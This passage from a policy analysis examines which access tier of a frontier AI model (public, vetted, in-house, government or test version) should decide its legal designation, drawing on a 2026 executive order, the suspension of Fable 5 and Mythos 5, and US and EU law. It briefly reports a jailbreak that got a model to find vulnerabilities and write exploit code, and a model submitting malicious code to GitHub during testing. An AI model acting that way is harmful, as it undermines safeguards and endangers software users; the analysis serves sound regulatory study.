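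The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which is usually earlier than the public release. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical Kestrel model plans to open its expert tier on 1 March and its public tier on 1 June. The government's access could begin on 30 January. If the 30 days ended on the public release date, access could begin as late as 2 May, when forty outside organisations would already have been using the most permissive version for two months. Press accounts, such as Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order's wording is stricter than this for a model that starts with a vetted tier.

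A May draft of the executive order instead asked developers to share their models at least 90 days before public release and to give certain critical infrastructure providers access, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026).

The final order also promotes restricted access. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Designation under the order can therefore lead to wider access for defenders, while most of the laws discussed earlier mainly add duties for the developer of a designated model.

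The order does not specify which version of a model the NSA should test. It refers only to "AI models" and to models "under development", and does not mention safeguards. The NSA seems likely to test the underlying model, because a test of cyber capability is not very informative if a classifier blocks the answers, and a model still under development may not have its final safeguards. But the order would also allow the NSA to test a version with safeguards, and outsiders would probably not find out, because the process is classified.

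This secrecy is one of the main criticisms of the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while the government keeps the final decision. It also notes that the order has no criteria for trusted partners, and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish some. Public criteria would matter a great deal for tiered models, because the least restricted version often goes to trusted partners.

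### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, White House staff went over the finished framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Companies had commented on an earlier draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final copy. The White House does not plan to publish the framework. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process, and the threshold is also classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order does not classify the framework itself.

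Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios's *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing sources, that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". During the 30-day review, fewer employees can access the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

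The definition was still vague in September. One source told Axios that the government basically expects developers to know when they are making a new frontier model (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). That standard gives developers little guidance on whether two versions of one model count separately.

The framework leaves out open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. According to Axios' sources, it explicitly says that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. Oddly for a system concerned with access, it may therefore cover a closed model that only forty vetted organisations can use, but not an equally capable model that anyone can download and train not to refuse requests. This gap matters less as long as open models trail the best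 closed ones by several months, as AISI found in July. It would matter more if an open model caught up, or if a developer released a model's weights partly to avoid the review.

### Does the government test with safeguards on or off?

No published rule specifies how to treat models with two tiers, but there are some clues. At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. This may mean that the government wants to test models with their public safeguards, which a nearly finished model is more likely to have. But it may just want the final weights, since an early checkpoint may be weaker than the finished model. A developer could follow the advice and still switch off the classifiers for the test.

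Anthropic has described its arrangement more clearly. At the end of June, it promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. The partners can then measure what the models can do and separately test how well the safeguards hold. Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response.

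The government seems able to examine both the underlying model and the public version, at least for Anthropic. But that doesn't determine which result counts if the NSA has to decide whether to designate the model.

### June 2026: both versions go offline

The best evidence of how federal officials treat tiers is a case that began a week after the executive order. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners.

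On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Export controls normally limit the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, but they can also apply to foreigners inside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the directive ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

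The directive did not apply to Anthropic's other models, and Americans could legally have kept using Fable and Mythos. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models, and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Developers can check nationality much more easily for a vetted tier than for a public one.

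The letter cited national security but did not specify the concern. Most of what is known about the reason comes from Anthropic, which says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

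The two versions then followed different schedules.

| Date | Fable 5, with full safeguards | Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | Cleared for "certain trusted partners" |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Back for a set of US organisations; talks continue about other partners |

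Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the partial clearance in a letter that Bloomberg News saw. He wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address "risks associated with the Covered Models" and had made significant progress (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. His phrase "Covered Models" resembles the executive order's "covered frontier model", but the reporting does not indicate that the NSA had designated either version. The agencies still had more than a month to develop the test.

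The executive order's promise not to create a mandatory licence also provided no protection here, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises. The Commerce Department was using export controls, a separate power. A model can therefore face a binding restriction in the United States without being designated.

### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Anthropic had red-teamed Fable's safeguards with the US government and others before the launch, so officials knew something about them before the Amazon report. The company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases,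 but wants a law that makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Anthropic also disputed how much the jailbreak had revealed. When it gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, an attacker could have got the same help from other models as from Fable.

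The weaker models' success is good evidence that these particular flaws were easy to find. It is weaker evidence about the method, because it does not show how Fable would have done with the same prompts on harder software. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the cyber capabilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result. Officials might also have wanted to stop access before finding out how much the method could expose, especially since Fable had been public for only three days.

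CAISI tested Fable's safeguards with and without the classifier that Anthropic added to block the technique. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. This supports Anthropic's view that the original safeguards were not unusually weak. That result does not explain why the government first restricted a model with such safeguards, and the Commerce Department has not published its reasoning.

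### How the government treated the two tiers

The Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. People with access to Mythos 5 did not need the method, because the cyber safeguards were already off. Yet the order applied to both versions. The most likely explanation is that officials were worried about foreign access to the model the two versions share. If so, the jailbreak mattered because it suggested that a foreign user could get through Fable's safeguards to that model.

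The government's response does not match any one of the four rules described earlier. Under a strict least-restricted-tier rule, the jailbreak would have been irrelevant, because Mythos had the same capabilities on 9 June as on 12 June. Glasswing partners had also been using Mythos Preview since April without a similar order. Under a strict public-tier rule, officials would have restricted Fable and at most added conditions to Mythos. Officials combined the two approaches by restricting the whole model in response to a failure in the public tier.

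Two weeks later, the government allowed access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer refusals, before Fable. Far fewer people could use Mythos 5, and the clearance covered only some of the roughly 200 firms in Glasswing. Wingrove and Metz thought the continued restriction on Fable showed that the government was wary of making the technology broadly available, even with Anthropic's limits. If they are right, officials gave more weight to how many people could use a version, and who they were, than to what it would refuse.

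After 30 June, the less restricted version again had the tighter access conditions. Anyone in a country that Anthropic serves could use Fable, while Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which domestic and foreign partners could have Mythos. The government had lifted the export controls on both versions, so this difference no longer followed from the June order. It worked much like a tier condition, but no published rule established it. In September, access to Mythos 5.1 was again limited at first, this time to US organisations.

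### Other explanations for the June order

The government may have cleared Mythos before Fable for practical reasons that had little to do with risk. The order concerned foreign nationals, and the government could approve a short list of American organisations more easily than Anthropic could check the nationality of every Fable user. Anthropic also had to fix a known bypass in Fable, while no bypass was holding up Mythos. Mythos may have been ready first, or the government may have put it first because defenders of critical infrastructure needed it. The available facts fit these explanations about as well as they fit a deliberate judgment that vetted access is safer.

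The original order may also have had political motives. Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Anthropic was challenging that decision in court. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security.

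The evidence on whether the government meant to punish Anthropic is mixed. Anthropic says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and that model faced no export controls. But GPT-5.5 was older and less capable, so officials may have had other reasons to treat it differently. The administration also pressured OpenAI over its next release and lifted the restrictions on Anthropic within three weeks. Neither would be likely if its only aim had been to hurt Anthropic.

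Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's publicity, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually. If he is right, officials applied Anthropic's April warnings about Mythos Preview to the public version of its successor. That would be close to the reasoning behind a least-restricted-tier rule, but there is no direct evidence that officials thought this way.

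### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a similar experience with the model family that includes GPT-5.6 Sol, but the government intervened before the public release. On 26 June, the day of the partial clearance for Mythos, OpenAI said it would give a preview of GPT-5.6 to select partners that the US government had approved, and would widen access in the coming weeks. Wingrove and Metz report that the administration had asked for this arrangement. The model launched on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

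The preview was a stage of the launch rather than a permissive tier, since the reports do not describe it as refusing less than the later public version. The government was deciding who could have a new model first, much as the executive order intended for trusted partners, although the framework would not be ready until August.

Google said on 21 July that it had also made 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the government before release, Forlini reports. The name suggests a specialist security version. If so, the government was looking at that version separately, rather than relying only on tests of the general model.

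All this was formally voluntary, but developers had just seen Anthropic take two models offline, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. By December the White House's SI Force had gone further, setting a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

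### What Congress is considering

Three proposals in Congress would give the government formal powers of this kind: the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's rules would continue to apply.

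Hashim and colleagues do not describe any of the three proposals as choosing between access tiers. The proposals differ in who tests a model and when, which affects the version evaluators are likely to see.

| Proposal | Tests | Version that evaluators would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company test models before internal or external deployment | The version that staff are about to use, perhaps before the public safeguards exist |
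| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations verify models, and the developer needs approval before release | The version that the developer wants to release first |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations verify models, with no binding federal safety standards | Unclear; the July text refers to models "made available or used" in commerce |

The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors first outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, would probably come closest to an underlying-model rule. If Kestrel's staff started using the model in January, evaluators would have to test it before then, possibly before the developer had built the classifiers for the public version. A later test, before external deployment, could cover the public or expert version with its actual safeguards. Models would also have to meet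 government safety standards. Kestrel's result could depend on whether those standards apply to what a model can do or to the risk that remains after safeguards.

The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's current approach into a formal licensing system. Its effect on tiers would depend on whether a licence covers a whole model or a particular release. Suppose the regulator approves Kestrel's public version, which completes 3 of 100 attack tasks, and the developer later opens the expert version, which completes 80. The developer would need a second approval only if the first was limited to the public release. A licence for the whole model would encourage developers to apply with their safest version, unless evaluators also tested the others.

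More of the FRONTIER Act's wording is public, but that wording dates from July and Trahan has since revised it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), treats risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore count its safeguards in the model's favour, which the EU does not allow when it classifies a model. The developer would still have to account for its vetted tiers, since a version of the model for forty organisations is also "made available".

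The July bill also had tiers, but its requirements, including audits and incident reports, varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A large developer would not have had lighter duties for a model just because few people could use it.

The July bill's rules on incidents depended even less on access. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, counts four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the bill, three of which require no actual harm. They include unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model. It concludes that a model's escape from a test environment would probably qualify, even though no customer had used that version.

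Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. During that time, the Secretary could act much as in the June intervention, now with clear authority from Congress, but most of the new system for testing the versions and telling them apart would not yet be in place.

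## Do test, in-house and government versions count as tiers?

Nearly every frontier model has a version without safeguards. Anthropic used a "helpful only" version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had no safeguards, in some of its risk tests. SecureBio tested a similar variant of GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI. No customer could sign up for either version. If such versions count as access tiers, the least-restricted-tier rule would base nearly every frontier model's designation on a version without safeguards.

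Suppose a law designates any model that completes at least 50 of 100 attack tasks. The developer of Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier, closes both vetted tiers and sells only the public version, which completes 3. In the laboratory, with every safeguard off, Kestrel still completes 90. If the laboratory version counts as a tier, the law designates Kestrel whatever the developer offers to outsiders, and the least-restricted-tier rule becomes the underlying-model rule. If it doesn't count, a developer might avoid designation by changing labels, for example by calling forty paying customers "evaluation partners".

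Two tests could help decide which versions count as tiers. The first, an own-ends test, is whether people outside the company can use the version for their own purposes. The second, a visibility test, is whether an independent body can see how people use it. The visibility test is awkward because a regulator could treat hidden use as a reason to leave a version out, since nobody could enforce conditions on it, or as a reason to count it, since nobody would notice misuse. Leaving such versions out would reward secrecy, so the test makes more sense if they count.

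### Versions for evaluators

Evaluators switch safeguards off to tell whether a model is refusing a task or can't do it. Kestrel's 3 could come from a weak model or from a strong one behind good classifiers, and the difference matters to anyone worried about jailbreaks or stolen weights. Testing the safeguards requires leaving them on, so an evaluator who also wants to measure capability needs two versions of the model. Anthropic ran most of its published tests of Mythos Preview on the finished model with safeguards, and used the helpful-only version for some analyses under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also let outside groups, including government organisations, test the model for risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

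How much access outside evaluators should get is unsettled. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. Some security researchers don't know what kind of access they have. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to require access and can appoint independent experts to run the tests, but developers are reluctant to open their models to a regulator. Counting test versions as tiers would probably make them more reluctant, because handing over a model without safeguards could itself lead to designation.

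*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) explicitly excludes sharing a model from its definition of deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. Kestrel's developer could therefore send an unguarded copy to a testing laboratory without first publishing a transparency report.

The exemption has little other effect. Kestrel is still a frontier model because of its training compute. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes risks from developing and storing a model, so a large developer would have trouble leaving the test version out of its risk assessment.

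The EU relies on timing instead. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Once Kestrel is on sale in Europe, its developer has duties under the Act, and the Commission defines a model broadly enough that the unguarded test copy is part of Kestrel.

California's phrase "primary purpose" is open to interpretation. Suppose a bank has Kestrel without safeguards for six months. The bank uses it to attack its own network, repairs the flaws it finds, and sends the developer a monthly report on how the model behaved. The reports are a kind of evaluation, but the bank would want Kestrel even if nobody read them. The bank is using the model for its own ends, so its version counts as an access tier under the own-ends test.

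Suppose a testing laboratory, while measuring Kestrel's skill, finds a serious flaw in a real web browser and reports it to the browser's maker. Glasswing partners use Mythos for this kind of work. But the laboratory's copy is not a tier, even though the work helped somebody else, because the laboratory wanted to learn about Kestrel and loses access when the test ends.

The visibility test is harder to apply here because the laboratory is usually the independent body that checks the developer, and there may be nobody checking the laboratory. Test versions can also do damage without being tiers. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July when the model submitted malicious code to GitHub. A law that leaves test versions out of designation would still need rules on how evaluators contain them.

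### Versions inside the company

A developer's staff often have a new model well before its customers do. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available inside the company on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its public release, according to Pistillo. Employees may use such models for anything from legal work to designing the next model, and a company can keep a model in-house permanently.

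In-house versions of a model can still have safeguards. A company could give most employees a version with ordinary refusals and a few researchers a version with none. Contractors may also have access, as the reported leak of Mythos Preview showed.

Companies set many of the rules for in-house use themselves. Anthropic was worried that Mythos Preview might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely. The model passed, but Anthropic later reported that in-house use had revealed problems in the company's own safety processes that the review had missed.

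California law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they review their risk assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. The framework must also address the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this requirement to growing concern about AI systems that evade safety controls.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, including those from in-house use, within 15 days.

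California therefore treats an in-house model as a source of risk but not as a release, and a developer does not have to publish a transparency report just because its own staff use the model.

### In-house models under EU law

The EU's position is less settled. Duties for general-purpose models depend on whether a developer has placed the model on the market, which seems to exclude a model that only the developer's staff can use. But recital 97 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes an exception only for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

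Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer places a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If Kestrel's developer used an in-house version to check software for European clients, the model would be on the market even though no client could prompt it. Using Kestrel only to tidy up staff meeting minutes probably wouldn't count as placing it on the market.

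The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Read literally, this would cover even a very large model used only to tidy up meeting minutes. But a recital helps to interpret a law and cannot override its articles. The main textual argument for excluding in-house models is that the article on the Act's scope mentions only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models, and mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems.

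Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers in-house models, but sets out several arguments for including them. Companies rarely use a model without first building it into a system with tools and an interface, and the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use in the Union". Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into such a system and put the system into service. Excluding in-house general-purpose models would also mean, oddly, that the Act covered a company's weaker, specialised in-house models but not its most capable ones.

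An American company whose staff used the model only in California would have a better case for being outside the Act, at least if nobody used the model's output in Europe.

A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might try to claim this for a model that helps to design its successors. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. EU chemicals law similarly limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts scaling up production as product research. By analogy, a small experiment with a model in an isolated system might be exempt, but a model that writes code for next year's commercial release probably would not be.

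These arguments matter most for models that outsiders can't access at all, because the Act already covers in-house versions of a model on sale in Europe.

### Are in-house versions tiers?

In-house versions are usually not tiers under the own-ends test, because the people who use them are working for the developer. The visibility test suggests that they are tiers, because California officials receive the developer's summaries rather than seeing how employees use the model. But if poor visibility alone made a version a tier, almost every in-house model would be one, and the least-restricted-tier rule would again depend only on the underlying model.

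Services are a hard case for the own-ends test. Suppose Kestrel's staff run the unguarded version against clients' networks and sell each client a report. The client chooses the target and gets the findings but cannot steer the model. The client is still using Kestrel for its own ends, and the Commission's guidelines on internal processes support counting this use. A regulator could reasonably call it a tier, though much narrower than direct access.

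Suppose instead that the staff have the unguarded Kestrel write most of the code for the developer's next model. A hidden flaw in that code could eventually affect millions of people, far more than a report to one client. The in-house version is still not an access tier under the own-ends test, because no outsider chose any of the tasks. The test does not measure danger, so a law that used it to define tiers would need separate duties for in-house risks, like those California has.

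### What government versions refuse less

Some governments have their own versions. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that refuse less often when users give them classified material and are better at interpreting intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages important to national security. When Anthropic announced the models, it limited access to people working in classified environments.

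Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March during its dispute with the Pentagon, adds that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in more detail how the protections differed, relying mostly on undisputed facts.

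| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Ordinary refusals | Fewer refusals in national security work |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Bans uses such as exploiting cyber vulnerabilities and designing weapons | Allows offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection |

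Claude Gov kept some safeguards. Anthropic says the model went through the same safety testing as other Claude models, and the usage policy for the Pentagon still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But these limits on use were only contract terms, which Anthropic could not enforce technically. The company can watch traffic and block requests on its public service, but it had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude Gov.

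Anthropic said in an April court filing that it had no "kill switch" for a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

### The dispute over usage limits

A dispute over these limits led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of them but refused to give up the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The label is about whether the government can trust a supplier, so it is not a model designation in the sense used here.

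The courts have reached different results under different laws. In August, the California district court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully, and found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back-door access to its technology once a national security system was using it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work. Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

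The appeals court was concerned with how Anthropic might design the model, while the district court's finding was about access after delivery. Both matter for access tiers because a developer has a great deal of control over a government version before delivery but very little knowledge of what happens afterwards. If a law required monitoring of that version, the agency or an inspector with access to the agency's network would have to do it.

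### Exemptions for defence and government use

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market for military, defence or national security purposes, as Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* explains. Article 2(3) limits the exclusion to systems placed on the market exclusively for these purposes. If a European defence ministry bought a version of Kestrel for military use only, its system would be outside the Act, but Kestrel itself would stay in the systemic-risk class because of the public version. A model sold only to defence ministries would be harder to classify, because the exclusion applies to systems and the systemic-risk class applies to models.

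California's exemption is narrower, leaving "lawful activity of the federal government" out of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Kestrel's developer would therefore not have to assess the risk of a US agency lawfully using the model to shut down a foreign power grid. The exemption does not mention foreign governments or criminals who steal an agency's copy.

Supplying a model to a government agency still counts as deployment under SB 53, so a new or substantially modified government version needs a transparency report. The developer may redact details to protect national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

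### Are government versions tiers?

A version that an agency uses for its own work is clearly a tier under the own-ends test. If the work is classified, the visibility test is another reason to count the version, because the developer cannot see the work and an ordinary regulator probably can't either.

The least-restricted-tier rule would be hard to apply if the government version were the most permissive one and a civilian regulator lacked the clearance to test it. The regulator could test the developer's laboratory version instead, but the result would depend on the underlying model rather than on what any agency had received.

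Some government use is not secret. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using commercial Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. That August, Anthropic also agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government, so its possible users extended well beyond the military and intelligence agencies.

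Suppose a health agency had a version of Kestrel with looser biology safeguards on an unclassified network. An auditor could inspect how the agency's scientists used it, so the visibility test would give no reason to count this version as a tier. It would still be one, because the scientists would be using it for their own work. A regulator could treat it much like a vetted version for a university or drug company.

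The hardest government case is an agency that both tests models and has other uses for them. The NSA, which decides whether a model is a covered frontier model, also gathers foreign intelligence. If it had early access to Kestrel, its staff could measure the model's cyber skills one day and use it to look for flaws in a foreign government's network the next. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this with any model. If it did so with Kestrel, the test version would become a government tier even though its weights and safeguards had not changed, and people outside the government might not know.

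## What speaks for the least restricted tier, and what for the public one?

People have argued for years about who may use powerful AI models, but much less about which version of a model should decide its legal status. Work on access contains parts of the case for each rule, and the rest is a reconstruction from what developers and governments have said and done.

### The case for the least restricted tier

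Toh and Jain come closest to stating this case. They rate an AI system on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and its declared use and proven safety, then place it in the highest class that any of these ratings indicates. Their autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it runs. A 3 or 4 pushes a system towards the top class even if its other ratings are unremarkable. If testers have shown that they can remove a system's safeguards, it may go up a class until the developer supplies better evidence. Unlike a designation, though, which sets out what a developer must do, these classes determine who may use a system.

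An argument about designation needs four premises:

- A model is dangerous if anyone outside the company can use its dangerous abilities, however few those people are.
- Vetting and filters sometimes fail.
- If only the public version counted, a developer could avoid designation by moving dangerous functions behind an application form.
- Missing a dangerous model is worse than designating a safe one.

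The obvious objection to the claim about danger is that ability is only part of risk. As the earlier sum of expected misuse showed, the hypothetical model Kestrel may be less dangerous when it completes 80 of 100 attack tasks for forty expert organisations than when a version of it completes 30 for fifty thousand strangers. Supporters of the rule can answer that some duties depend little on the number of users. Protecting the weights against theft, for example, matters about as much with forty customers as with forty million.

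But the threat of theft supports judging the underlying model rather than the least restricted tier, because Kestrel's weights would be just as dangerous if the expert tier had never opened. Anyone who favors judging the least restricted tier must also argue that outside use matters in itself. Perhaps it does, because outsiders pursue aims that the developer did not choose, or because a regulator can more easily inspect a version on sale than one in a laboratory.

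There is good evidence that vetting and filters fail. Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group combined a commercially available model with its own supporting software, so it did not need a vetted account.

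Such failures may be a reason for regulators to test the public version harder, with skilled attackers and custom software. If Kestrel's public version completes 3 tasks for an ordinary user and 10 for an expert at jailbreaks, 10 is the better measure of what the public can get from it. However, testers find only the jailbreaks they have time to discover, and someone may find a better one a week later. Testing the permissive version gives an upper limit that does not depend on which jailbreaks testers find. The drawback is that a developer with excellent filters and one with useless filters get the same result if both offer the same expert version, so the designation gives neither a reason to improve its filters.

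Suppose Kestrel's developer restores exploit writing for anyone who fills in a form and waits two days, and 200,000 people do so. The public version still completes 3 tasks, so a simple public-tier rule would leave Kestrel undesignated.

Critics can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI required users to apply for access for cyber work before any law rewarded the companies for it. But none of the laws described earlier classifies models by how dangerous the public version is, so past behaviour is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a law that did. A better reply is that the law could treat a tier as public once it admits almost anyone. That would help, but any fixed limit gives developers a reason to stay just below it, and some would probably cap a tier at 9,900 users if the limit were 10,000.

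A developer could also get around the least-restricted-tier rule by closing the expert tier before the official test and reopening it afterwards, unless the law required a new test when the tier reopened.

### How much worse is a missed model?

The claim that missing a dangerous model is worse than designating a safe one can be made more precise. Let *p* be the probability that a model needs the duties that come with designation. Let *L* be the loss if the regulator fails to designate a model that needs them, and *C* the cost of designating one that doesn't. Designation is then worthwhile if

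*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If designating a model that doesn't need the duties is as bad as missing one that does, the regulator should designate a model only when it is more likely than not to need them. If missing one is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 11, or about 9%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, to about 1%. Someone who expects a missed model to lead to a disaster will therefore designate on quite weak evidence, and may reasonably judge a model by the most alarming version available.

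But *C* includes more than paperwork. If a designation leads a developer to close its expert tier, it also includes the attacks that defenders would have prevented with that tier. The harm to hospitals that stay vulnerable because nobody found a flaw has to be weighed against the harm to hospitals that would be attacked with undesignated models if there were no rule.

### The high-water mark in federal computer security

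US federal agencies have rated their computer systems by a similar principle for about two decades. The standards agency NIST set out the method in two documents, FIPS 199 and FIPS 200.

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) tells agencies to rate the harm that could result if someone disclosed, altered or made unavailable each type of information on a system. Each type gets a rating of low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For each of these three, the system gets the highest rating of any information it holds, which NIST calls the "high water mark". One of NIST's examples is a power plant's control system.

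| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| System as a whole | Low | High | High |

NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) then reduces the three ratings to one. A system with a single "high" rating is a high-impact system, and a system's overall level determines which security controls the agency starts from. The sensor data therefore makes the power plant's whole system high-impact, even though the system also holds paperwork. Agencies must set the level before they select controls, so good defences cannot lower it. The European Commission similarly does not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving an AI model out of the systemic-risk class.

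NIST uses a single level because the three kinds of harm depend on each other. An intruder who steals an administrator's password to read files can usually alter or delete them too. This reasoning applies to AI models when the danger is theft, since someone who steals Kestrel's weights gets every version that shares them. It applies less well to ordinary misuse, because a person who chats with the public version gets no closer to the expert version unless the filters fail.

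Route Fifty's *When systems are connected, can any be called low impact?* (2009) accepted the idea of matching defences to risk, but argued that this was becoming harder to do soundly. If an intruder can cross easily from one system to another, a low rating for the first means little. A jailbreak similarly lets a user cross the boundary between two access tiers.

### Does the high-water mark over-classify?

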